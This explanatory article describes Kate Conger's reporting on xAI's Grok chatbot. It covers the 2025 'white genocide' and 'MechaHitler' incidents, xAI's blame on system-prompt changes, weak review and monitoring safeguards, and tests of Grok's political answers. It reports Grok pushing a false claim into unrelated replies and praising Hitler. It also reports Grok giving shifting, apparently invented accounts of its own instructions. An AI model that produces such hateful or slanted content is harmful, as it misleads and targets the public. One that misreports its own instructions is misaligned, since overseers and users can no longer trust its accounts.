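# Kate Conger's reporting on Grok and Elon Musk's "anti-woke" AI

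## Kate Conger, xAI and the promise of an unfiltered chatbot

Kate Conger is a technology reporter for The New York Times who covers Elon Musk and his social network X, formerly Twitter. From May 2025 she wrote repeatedly about Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI launched in November 2023 and built into X. Musk presented Grok as a "truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots he considers "woke", by which he means biased to the left. Conger and her colleagues reported on false and antisemitic claims that Grok posted on X, measured how its political answers changed during 2025, and estimated how many sexualized images it posted around the start of 2026.

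### Conger's beat and her articles on Grok

Conger has covered the technology industry for more than a decade. Her Penguin Random House author biography lists hackers, labor uprisings in the gig economy and the use of AI in autonomous weapons among her subjects. A 2026 speaker biography from NLGJA, the association of LGBTQ+ journalists, adds the political influence of billionaires. Before she joined the Times, she worked at the technology site Gizmodo, where she and Dell Cameron reported in 2018 that Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyze drone footage.

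She and Ryan Mac, also a Times reporter, wrote *Character Limit: How Elon Musk Destroyed Twitter*, a book about Musk's purchase of the network and what he did with it. Penguin Press published it on September 17, 2024, and Kirkus Reviews called it an "engrossing, precise account" in a starred review. Because the subtitle is a verdict on Musk, a reader who thinks well of him may fairly wonder whether Conger came to Grok with her mind made up. Her reporting on the chatbot depends less on her judgment than that worry suggests, because Grok posted much of the material in public.

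Her bylined articles about Grok include:

- May 16, 2025: *Employee's Change Caused xAI's Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics*, on unprompted replies about "white genocide".
- July 8, 2025: *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Shares Antisemitic Posts on X*, on replies that praised Hitler.
- September 2, 2025: *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, with Stuart A. Thompson, Teresa Mondría Terol and Dylan Freedman, a test of Grok's political answers.
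- October 6, 2025: *Elon Musk Gambles on Sexy A.I. Companions*, on Grok's flirtatious animated characters.
- January 22, 2026: *Musk's Chatbot Flooded X With Millions of Sexualized Images in Days, New Estimates Show*, with Freedman and Thompson, the image count that The New York Times (2026) published after a wave of complaints.

### What Musk promised

Musk helped found OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and left its board in 2018. In April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, he told the television host Tucker Carlson that the chatbot was being "trained to be politically correct". He proposed a rival, "TruthGPT", which he described as a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the nature of the universe.

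Musk's complaint was about safety as well as politics. He treats political correctness as a form of untruth, and he argues that training a powerful system to say false things is dangerous. When he announced xAI in July 2023, he called a politically correct AI "incredibly dangerous" and cited HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Many researchers who don't share his politics also worry about models that learn to deceive.

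Grok followed in November 2023, first for a limited group of paying X users. xAI advertised that, unlike other chatbots, Grok would draw on current posts from X and answer "spicy" questions that rival systems refused. In practice, "unfiltered" meant fewer refusals and a ruder, more joking tone.

Within weeks, some of Musk's own admirers complained that Grok's answers were as "woke" as ChatGPT's. Musk replied that the internet, the source of its training text, was full of "woke" material. He said Grok would improve and that xAI would move it closer to political neutrality. In February 2025 the company released Grok 3, which Musk said had used ten times more computing power than the previous version. The Columbia Journalism Review's *On Musk, Grok, and the Press* noted at the time that xAI promoted Grok 3 as "maximally truth-seeking". That June, Musk proposed that Grok rewrite the body of human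 knowledge, removing errors and filling gaps, and that xAI then train the next model on the result.

In March 2026, Musk promoted a later version, Grok 4.20, as "BASED". The word is internet slang for holding an opinion without apology, and the American right usually uses it to praise opinions that offend liberals.

These descriptions do not all name the same goal. A "truth-seeking" chatbot would follow the evidence, even to conclusions that Musk dislikes. A politically neutral one would set out the main positions on a contested question without favoring any. A "based" one would take a side, or at least willingly provoke one. Musk has used all of these terms for Grok without ranking them, which makes the promise as a whole hard to test. If an answer moves to the right, the change might correct an error or introduce a new slant. Telling which requires checking the answer against the facts,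 which is possible only when facts can settle the question.

### The slant of other chatbots

There is good evidence for Musk's premise that chatbots lean left. In *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models from several companies, and most of the tests placed most of the models left of center. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the answers that 24 models gave to political questions. Respondents saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all of the models. They perceived a stronger slant in xAI's models than in those of any other company except OpenAI, which is at least consistent with Musk's dissatisfaction with Grok.

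There is also a well-known case of a company overcorrecting. In February 2024 Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced images that included Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to exclude requests for which a range made no sense. Google had put a social aim ahead of historical accuracy, if only by accident, which is very close to what Musk had been warning about.

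Stated fairly, Musk's argument is roughly that every chatbot reflects its makers' choices about what to reward and what to refuse, and that the people making those choices at the large AI companies tend to share a political outlook. Hundreds of millions of people now take answers from these systems, and many cannot see the choices behind them. A competitor that makes different choices would, in his view, give the public something to compare them with.

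Political questionnaires force a model to pick from fixed options, and the same model may answer differently, or decline to take a side, when it can write freely. On some questions, the evidence also favors what one party believes, so agreeing with that party doesn't prove bias. These cautions don't make the slant disappear, but they do mean that a model can score left of center on a test without being untruthful. Musk's case depends on treating the two as more or less the same.

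Another difficulty is that the argument applies equally to a slant in the other direction. If the problem with ChatGPT is that a few people at one company decide what millions will read about politics, then a chatbot that one man adjusts until he likes its answers has the same problem, more severely. Much of Conger's reporting concerns whether Musk did this with Grok.

### What shapes an answer

A chatbot like Grok runs on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece and picks one, with some randomness. In shorthand, the model assigns a probability

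P(answer | s, r, q; θ)

to each possible answer. Here q is the conversation so far, including the user's question. The other symbols stand for the things that a company can influence: θ is the set of internal numbers that training produces, s is the system prompt, and r is any text that the software fetches for the model before it replies.

Training comes first and costs the most. The company starts with a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. The software repeatedly hides the next piece of a passage, has the network predict it, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right prediction more likely. This stage takes weeks or months on thousands of chips and produces a model that can continue almost any text but is not yet good at answering questions. In a second stage, the company shows the model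 examples of good answers. People or other models also rate the model's own answers, and further adjustments make highly rated answers more likely. At xAI, the people who labeled data and judged answers for Grok were the company's largest division until it laid off 500 of them in September 2025.

Political slant can enter at either stage. Musk blames the internet text used in the first. Rozado also gave his tests to several models that had been through only that stage, and their scores fell near the center, which suggests that the slant comes mostly from the examples and ratings used in the second. This evidence is weak, because these models often answered incoherently. If the result holds up, cleaner training text would reduce Grok's slant less than Musk expects, and xAI's instructions to its raters would matter more.

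The system prompt is much simpler. It is a page or more of written instructions that the company's software places before every conversation, and the user normally does not see it. It may specify the model's name, the length of its replies, which sources to distrust or how to handle politics. The prompt gives the model more text to take into account but does not change its parameters. An employee can therefore change a chatbot's behavior for every user by editing a few sentences, and can undo the change as quickly. But the model may apply an instruction in ways its writer did not foresee. A sentence meant for political questions can alter the tone of replies about cooking or baseball. xAI blamed such instructions, not the model's training, for both the May and July 2025 incidents.

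That summer, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and promised a fix by morning. The new answer, according to New England Public Media's (2025) introduction to a radio interview with Conger, was "low fertility rates", a long-standing concern of Musk's. A company can hardly retrain a large model overnight, so such a fast change suggests that xAI edited the system prompt.

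The last influence is the text that the model reads before it replies. Its training data stops at some date, so Grok can run a search when a user asks about today's news. The software then copies posts from X or passages from web pages into the model's input, and the model tends to repeat what is there. Even a carefully trained model with an evenhanded system prompt can give a lopsided or false answer if the posts it retrieves are lopsided or false. What Grok searches for also affects the answer. Within a week of Grok 4's release in July 2025, users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering, in one case after a question about the conflict in the Middle East that did not mention him.

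### Why Grok can answer differently in different places

People use Grok in several settings. On X, users tag Grok's account in a public thread and it replies there. The model reads the thread, which may contain jokes, insults or leading questions from strangers, and follows instructions written for short public posts. In the Grok app and on its website, users have private conversations with it. These use a different system prompt, have longer answers and don't include a thread from X.

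The third route is the API, which lets software developers send questions directly to the model. A developer can write a system prompt or leave it out, and can choose whether the model may search. Without a system prompt or search, the answers come closer to showing the effects of training alone, provided xAI adds no hidden instructions. The company may also run different versions of the model through different routes, or update one before another.

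A screenshot of an offensive reply on X shows that Grok posted it, but not whether the reply came from the model's training, its instructions, the thread or a search. Grok's answers also vary randomly, so the same question might get a milder reply a minute later. To isolate the cause, a tester has to keep the other factors constant and ask the same questions many times through the API, with one system prompt and then another. Such tests reveal little about what X users actually saw, however, because Grok's replies there were also shaped by xAI's instructions and other people's posts. Conger and her colleagues used both the public record and controlled tests.

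### Who owns Grok and X

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with a team of 11 researchers. In March 2025, xAI acquired the company that runs X in an exchange of shares, so the chatbot's maker now owned the network where the chatbot reads and writes posts. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then bought xAI. Tamsut (2026) reported the deal in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* on February 3, the day after it was announced. SpaceX first sold shares to the public that June.

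xAI has since changed its name twice. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, five months after the merger, according to Moon (2026) in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026) reported that in October Musk agreed to a user's suggestion to rename it SpaceXSI, for "super intelligence", which President Trump prefers to the term "artificial intelligence". The company adopted the new name that month. Grok's maker is now SpaceXSI, a subsidiary of SpaceX that owns X. The company was still called xAI during all the events that Conger covered in 2025 and January 2026.

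According to The Straits Times' *New York Times sues Musk’s SpaceXSI for copyright infringement over AI training* (2026), Conger's employer, The New York Times, sued SpaceXSI in federal court in San Francisco on December 7, 2026, alleging that the company had used millions of the newspaper's articles without permission to train Grok. The suit came more than ten months after the last of the articles listed above.

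## Two incidents of 2025, and how xAI explained them

Grok's X account failed publicly in May and July 2025, and both times xAI blamed the instructions Grok had received. There is little doubt about what Grok posted, because X users saved copies of the replies before xAI deleted them. The causes are harder to establish, because outsiders could infer only part of the mechanism, and the account of who changed the instructions and why comes almost entirely from xAI.

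### The February precedent

xAI had given a similar explanation in February 2025, after X users found that a new line in Grok's system prompt made it disregard sources that named Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. Babuschkin wrote that this person, who had come from OpenAI, "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI reversed the change.

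Babuschkin's account may well be accurate, but it isn't very reassuring, because it implies that one employee could change the answers every X user received without anyone else's approval.

### May 14: "white genocide" under unrelated questions

On Wednesday, May 14, Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on other subjects. Musk has promoted the false claim that the country is carrying out a genocide against its white citizens. The subject was in the news that week because the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees.

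PinkNews' *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025) credits Conger's colleague Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at the Times, with spotting the replies that Wednesday. Others then reproduced them. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked Grok, "is this true?" Grok answered by discussing attacks on white farmers, as she told the Associated Press in an article carried by Newsday (2025). CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reported getting the same kind of reply when using several accounts. These tests rule out faked screenshots and a quirk of a single thread as explanations.

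Researchers worked out the likely mechanism before xAI gave an explanation. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta reasoned that text pasted in front of every user's question would produce just what people were seeing, while a careful change to the model's parameters would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but said xAI might instead have botched a round of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Or it might have amplified one concept inside the network, as Anthropic did in 2024 with a demonstration version of its Claude model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Golbeck suspected a fixed instruction because chatbot answers normally vary, and these kept making nearly identical points.

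Grok's explanations are much weaker evidence. On Wednesday it told CNBC that it appeared to have been instructed to address the topic, but by Thursday morning it was saying that nobody had programmed it to promote harmful ideologies. A chatbot can repeat instructions in its prompt, but it can also make them up just as fluently. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gave this warning about text that Grok had given the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci as the wording of the change.

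*Employee's Change Caused xAI's Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (The New York Times, 2025) brings together the public posts, the reaction of xAI's rivals and the company's statement. In it, Conger wrote that Grok would "falsely insist" that a genocide was under way, which goes further than her examples support. She illustrated the claim with a shortened version of Grok's reply to a question about how often HBO Max had changed its name. Fortune (2025) printed more of that reply, including a sentence in which Grok noted that courts and experts attribute the farm attacks to general crime. Grok ended another reply, to a baseball podcast, by saying there was no conclusive evidence of genocide, according to the full text quoted by 404 Media. In these replies Grok treated a false claim as an open question and pushed it on people who had asked about something else, which is bad enough,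 but it did not insist that the claim was true.

Riedl told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably when hidden instructions conflict with other instructions. Grok's hedging may be a sign of a similar conflict. If someone had instructed it to endorse the claim but its training favored a different answer, it would probably raise the subject and then waver.

### What xAI promised in May

xAI explained itself late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's X account had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to the company, an employee had bypassed the usual code review, and the change violated its policies and values.

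The headline of Conger's article presents the employee's role as fact, while the text more accurately attributes that claim to xAI. Outside evidence supports the claim that a prompt change caused the replies, but not that the employee acted alone, against the company's wishes. Grok raised views that Musk holds, so readers naturally wondered whether he had wanted the change, but a shared opinion is not evidence that he ordered it. CNN (2025) asked xAI whether it had suspended or fired the employee and whether it would name them, but had received no answer by publication.

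xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised to add checks so that no employee could edit the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub at once, as it had promised. That Thursday, the Associated Press found one there telling Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and did not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Conger connected this instruction to other odd replies that users were finding. When asked for biographical details of the actor Timothée Chalamet, Grok replied that it was cautious about mainstream sources on his career. It also gave a 60 to 70 percent chance that the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump had been at least partially staged, and suggested that people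 had manipulated Holocaust death tolls for political ends.

Conger observed that some of these answers seemed to show Grok working as intended. This possibility is more troubling than a rogue edit, because xAI had approved the text involved and was willing to show it to the public. The Week's *What Elon Musk's Grok AI controversy reveals about chatbots* reports that when users pressed Grok about the Holocaust answer, it blamed the unauthorized modification. The published instruction to distrust the mainstream is at least as plausible a cause.

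### July 4 to July 12: from an "improved" Grok to an apology

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced on X that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. By July 6, xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them well. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives that date in its summary of a later analysis by Conger and her colleagues. Also on July 6, TechCrunch reported that the "improved" Grok was criticizing Democrats and Hollywood's "Jewish executives". The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) lists the TechCrunch article.

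A much worse incident followed on Tuesday, July 8. Floods in Texas had killed over 100 people, including more than two dozen campers and staff at a Christian summer camp, and an X account using the name Cindy Steinberg called the children "future fascists". Grok condemned the post and then remarked on the surname: "Every damn time, as they say." CBS News reported that when users asked what it meant, Grok replied that people with such surnames, often Jewish, kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When one user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. Asked why, it described rounding people up, stripping them of their rights and sending them to camps, and called this effective. It also called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a robotic Hitler in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

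Conger covered the posts that day in The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Shares Antisemitic Posts on X* (2025). Neither X nor xAI answered her requests for comment, though a post on Grok's account said that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before it appeared. She also reported that xAI had that evening deleted the line about "politically incorrect" claims. Readers could check this because xAI had begun publishing its prompts.

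Musk first offered an explanation on Wednesday, writing in a post that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Several articles collected in the AI Incident Database's *Grok Chatbot Reportedly Posts Antisemitic Statements Praising Hitler on X* quote the post. On Wednesday night, he presented a new model, Grok 4, in a livestream.

xAI apologized early on Saturday, July 12, Eastern time, for what it called "horrific behavior". Conger's summary appeared in The New York Times' *Grok Chatbot Mirrored X Users' 'Extremist Views' in Antisemitic Posts, xAI Says* (2025). As she relayed the company's account, a code update on Monday had restored an older set of instructions for Grok's X account. They told Grok to be "maximally based", to be unafraid of offending the politically correct, and to understand the tone and context of users' posts and mimic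 them. As a result, xAI said, Grok mirrored X users too closely.

The full statement, xAI's *Update on where has @grok been*, adds detail that Conger left out. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and xAI switched the account's replies off at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, which fits the 16 hours it gave for the fault. Engineers then ran what they called ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing whether the bad replies stop. They blamed three lines:

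- one telling Grok to be blunt and unafraid to offend people who are politically correct;
- one telling it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post;
- one telling it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

This list does not include the phrase "maximally based," which a reader of Conger's summary might take for the main cause. By xAI's account, pushing Grok to match and entertain the user did at least as much harm as inviting it to offend.

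### Whether the explanations fit together

Musk's remark is consistent with the company's statement, since an instruction to reflect the tone of a post makes a model more compliant toward whoever wrote it. But Musk emphasized the users who manipulated Grok and left out that xAI had written the instruction. His explanation also doesn't cover every case. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) noted that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Even in the Steinberg exchange, the offensive post mocked dead children and was not antisemitic, so imitating it would not have produced the comment about the surname. Grok may have taken that idea from other posts in the thread or learned it in training.

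A bigger difficulty is that Grok was already giving answers about "Jewish executives" on July 6, while xAI dates the faulty update to the night of July 7. The restored instructions cannot have caused those earlier answers. They may explain why Grok went from insinuation to praising Hitler, but something else was already wrong, and the new line about "politically incorrect" claims is an obvious possible cause. Neither xAI's statement nor Conger's July 12 article discusses the earlier answers.

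xAI deleted one line from Grok's instructions on July 8 and blamed a different one four days later. The deleted line was public and required Grok to have good support for its claims, while the blamed line was part of the restored set and had no such condition. Perhaps xAI removed the visible line as a precaution and found the other only after its experiments. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found the deleted line back in the revised instructions, now with a demand for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found a version in the instructions for Grok 4 as well.

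The explanations conflict more sharply over the model itself. xAI said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", but in mid-July Musk complained that there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model for the system prompt to fix. Both can be partly right if xAI was describing what triggered the failure and Musk was describing what made it possible. The three lines could only have made the model more likely to produce Nazi slogans it had already learned. xAI said that no other service running on Grok's models was affected. If that is correct, it is good evidence that the trigger was in the setup for X, but it doesn't show that the model was sound, because a better-trained model might have refused to recommend Hitler even when given the same three lines.

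Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts, because they are still predicting the next word. On this view, xAI could not safely assume that an instruction to be blunt would produce only bluntness.

Soon afterward, users who asked the new Grok 4 model for its surname sometimes got the answer "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quoted on his blog, the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found jokes about the earlier incident. This time the trigger was retrieved text rather than restored instructions. xAI again responded by editing the prompt.

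Outsiders could check a fair amount of this because they had the posts, their times, the published prompts and the dates of changes on GitHub. The restored text included the line about not deferring to mainstream authority or media, in the same words that the Associated Press had found on GitHub in May, which supports xAI's claim that the text was old. Anyone with access to the API could also test whether the wording was dangerous by giving a Grok model the restored lines and some hostile posts. That test could not show which code ran on July 8, whether restoring the old lines was an accident, or what xAI's own tests had found beforehand.

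### Whether May's promises could have prevented July's failure

Publishing the prompts helped outsiders see the "politically incorrect" line, but they could not have learned about the restored instructions that way. According to xAI, software elsewhere in the system added those instructions to the model's input. The file on GitHub contains the text the company says it uses, and readers have to trust that the live system adds nothing to it.

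The stricter checks xAI promised in May were meant to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. They should have covered all the text the model receives, because in July a code update changed that text, and a check only on edits to the prompt file would have missed it. xAI did not call the July update unauthorized, so either reviewers approved it without noticing its effect or the new rules did not apply to it, and the company hasn't said which.

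Monitoring could only have limited the damage. xAI said its staff saw bad replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately, yet the account kept replying until 3:13 in the afternoon, more than three hours after they noticed. Switching off the replies during the investigation would have done xAI little harm and spared it some of the worst publicity.

The most promising safeguard was testing the complete system before each release, which xAI said it already did, including by posing as different kinds of X users and trying to provoke Grok. Baiting Grok as a hostile user, with the restored instructions in place, would have had a good chance of revealing the problem. Either nobody ran such a test on this update or it did not expose the problem. xAI said that after the incident it replayed the threads that had caused trouble and added more checks before release.

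xAI still regards Grok's public account as part of its safety work. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 31, cites the company's monitoring of Grok's conversations on X as an example of evaluating real-world use and reducing risks in real time. Such monitoring can be a sensible addition to testing, but it means users see a failure when the company does, or earlier.

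### Questions from Congress and a former engineer

On July 21, 2025, a bipartisan group of 14 senators and two House members wrote to Musk about Grok's antisemitic posts. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2025), they called xAI's failure to take reasonable precautions reckless and said Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. They asked what tests xAI runs before an update, whether it had followed a different process in May or July, whether it had seen warning signs, and which checks it had actually introduced after May.

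The letter is less careful about the history. It says that xAI blamed the May answer about the Holocaust on the unauthorized modification, but the xAI statement it cites concerned an instruction about one political topic. Grok's own output linked the modification to the Holocaust answer. The lawmakers requested written answers by August 11, though their letter, unlike a subpoena, could not legally compel a reply.

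Devin Kim, a former AI engineer at xAI, sued the company in a California state court in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He alleges that he complained repeatedly that xAI was neglecting safety, and that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. Barrientos, in *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns*, reports that Kim also alleges xAI put speed ahead of safety after the "MechaHitler" posts. These are one side's claims in an employment dispute, but the lawsuit could force xAI to hand over internal records, which could show what it changed after May and whether anyone tested the July update before it went live.

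## Testing whether Grok's political answers were moved to the right

The failures of May and July 2025 were visible in single screenshots, but a change in Grok's ordinary political answers is harder to detect because it takes many answers to establish. Conger, Stuart A. Thompson, Teresa Mondría Terol and Dylan Freedman analyzed thousands of answers for *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, which the Times published on September 2, 2025. They found that xAI had made Grok more conservative on many issues, though not all.

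### How the reporters ran the test

The reporters used 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder, they sent the questions to Grok through the API along with the system prompts that xAI had used at various dates. xAI had been publishing those prompts since May, so the reporters could reuse old ones to recreate, at least roughly, how Grok had behaved under them.

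In the shorthand P(answer | s, r, q; θ), they varied the system prompt s and kept the question q the same. If the parameters θ also stay the same and the model retrieves no text r, any consistent difference between two sets of answers must come from the prompt. Because Grok's answers vary randomly, sample size matters. Even 2,000 answers would be almost 50 per question, spread over the different prompts, which is enough to reveal a large shift but perhaps not a small one.

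Using an existing questionnaire also kept the reporters from choosing questions that would embarrass Musk. But few people on X ask Grok survey questions, and its replies to users' arguments and jokes may have shifted more or less than its questionnaire answers did.

### What changed between May and July

xAI rewrote Grok's instructions several times in those two months. The main versions, and what Grok answered under them, were as follows.

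| Date of prompt | Main instruction or change | Grok's answers |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Be skeptical, and do not defer blindly to mainstream authority or media | Declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent |
| July 6 | Make "politically incorrect" claims if well supported, and assume that media accounts are biased | Associated the left with more violence |
| July 8 | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line after the antisemitic posts | Said there were "potentially infinite" genders |
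| July 11 | Be more independent, and do not blindly trust mainstream media | Said there were only two genders; more than half of all answers had moved right |

On July 15 xAI restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the main result. By July 11, xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, particularly those about government or the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left.

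heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reported that Grok's answers on social topics had moved further left and that the gap between subject areas had widened. The Decoder wrote less precisely that Grok "still leaned left" on these topics, which sounds as if the answers had not moved. heise online also reported that an update immediately after the antisemitic posts swung the answers sharply to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days.

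Moving right on the economy and left on social questions resembles libertarianism more than the Republican Party's program. The instructions could plausibly produce this result, because a line telling a model to think independently and distrust authority doesn't specify a position on abortion, and the model may apply it to religious or traditional authority as readily as to newspapers. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that such a model is "not that easy to control", as quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). He added that Grok criticizes Musk and his positions every day.

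The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI offered to businesses without its editorial instructions. According to The Decoder, this version gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the instructions affected Grok's answers, but "neutral" may not mean centrist here, because most major chatbots lean left. If Grok without the instructions resembled them, it probably leaned left too, and a push to the right could have brought some answers closer to the center. The count of answers that moved shows which direction they moved but not where they ended up on the political spectrum.

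### Which side has been more violent since 2016

One of the 2025 examples is whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, a question that evidence can at least partly settle. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok said it could not answer "without neutral statistics".

In June, an X user asked Grok's public account about the same thing. Grok replied that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly" and gave the January 6 attack on the Capitol as an example, according to The New World's *Grok incurs its owner Musk’s ire*. Musk called this a "major fail" and "objectively false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". Gold pointed out in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot* that Grok had cited government sources, including the Department of Homeland Security. Within three days, Musk promised a major update and asked X users for "divisive facts" to help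 train Grok.

When the Times asked Grok the question under the July 6 prompt, Grok answered that "data and analysis suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents". The record of violence since 2016 had hardly changed since May, so the prompt is the best explanation for the new answer. It did not mention violence, but a model told to assume that media accounts are biased will give less weight to many of the sources that supported the June reply.

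Counting riots and vandalism can give a different ranking from counting only killings, so the July answer is not simply false. But The Decoder notes that several studies support the claim that right-wing violence has been deadlier, and the July answer replaced that claim with a vaguer one about incidents. Both replies appealed to "data", so a reader who saw only one could not have told that the answer depended on the month.

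X users noticed similar changes without running tests. Fortune (2025) reported on July 8 that Grok, citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization, had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". This is a single anecdote, but it fits the rightward shift that the Times later measured under the July 6 prompt.

### Musk's overnight fix

Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, then "low fertility rates" the next day. This change is weaker as a measurement, because two answers on consecutive days could differ by chance. It is stronger as evidence about Musk, because he had called the first answer an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it, and the second matched his own views.

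Which threat is greatest is a matter of judgment, so neither answer corrects a factual error in the other. A politically neutral chatbot would have set out several candidates. In practice, "truth-seeking" here meant giving an answer that Musk liked better.

It is less clear how xAI produced the new answer, since the main instructions reported for July 11 concern independence and distrust of the media, not birth rates. The model may have found the idea by looking up Musk's views, as Grok 4 sometimes did that month. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reported that it did so even when asked whether humans should colonize Mars. eWeek says a July update told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts. That claim needs better support, because the same article wrongly says the July antisemitic posts were blamed on a rogue employee.

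Conger discussed the analysis that October on the public radio program *Here & Now*. The program's introduction, carried by New England Public Media, led with the fertility example. In print, she and her co-authors were more cautious than that example might suggest. They wrote that the shifts "appear, in some cases, to reflect Musk's political priorities", according to the opening lines reposted in TelecomLive's *How Elon Musk is remaking Grok in his image*.

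### What a test of prompts can miss

The test measures how the system prompt affects a given model, but xAI was also changing the model. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reported that Musk had pledged in June to retrain Grok to answer divisive questions more to his liking. xAI then introduced Grok 4 on July 9, between the July 6 and July 11 prompts. Running every prompt on one model leaves out any effect of the retraining, while running the later prompts on the newer model would mix that effect with the effect of the prompts. X users may therefore have seen a larger or smaller shift than the prompts alone produced.

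The test also leaves out the threads and search results that Grok reads on X, and any unpublished instructions, like those xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts.

Musk's general intention is fairly clear. He complained that Grok was too "woke" and wrote in July that he was "working on fixing" it. The Times could not tell from Grok's answers whether he dictated particular changes or employees guessed what would please him. Musk could also argue, with some justification, that he was correcting a slant most chatbots share. The results are compatible with that defense, because survey questions about taxes or abortion are mostly about values and have no correct answer to measure the correction against.

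The change in Grok's answers on gender is harder to defend as a correction. On July 8 Grok endorsed the idea that there are infinitely many genders. On July 11 it dismissed the idea as "subjective fluff" and said that science recognized two. How many there are depends largely on what the word "gender" means, and both answers were too confident.

### Forced to choose a candidate

On October 21, 2026, less than two weeks before the midterm elections, the research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol which candidate to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. Convovo worked with Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, and queried the models through their APIs with web search turned on. Each prompt contained only the name of the race and an instruction to pick one candidate without hedging. Convovo asked each model about each race three times.

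IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's model picked Democrats 97 percent of the time. Both figures are percentages of answers, not races, and exclude refusals. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the journalist 林 (2026) gives the underlying counts from Convovo's published data, and the shares of all answers below are based on those counts.

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
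|---|---|---|
| Answers with search on (479 races, three each) | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Picks from the two major parties | 1,038 | 1,111 |
| Picks for the party it favored | 952 Republican (92%) | 1,082 Democratic (97%) |
| The same picks as a share of all answers | 66% | 75% |
| Races refused all three times, with search off and candidates listed | 441 of 479 | 43 of 479 |

These very lopsided results are weaker evidence of how strongly each model prefers one party than they seem. Candidates of the same party tend to agree on most issues, so a model that slightly prefers one party's positions and has to name a winner will pick that party again and again. Even a slight preference can produce a result above 90 percent.

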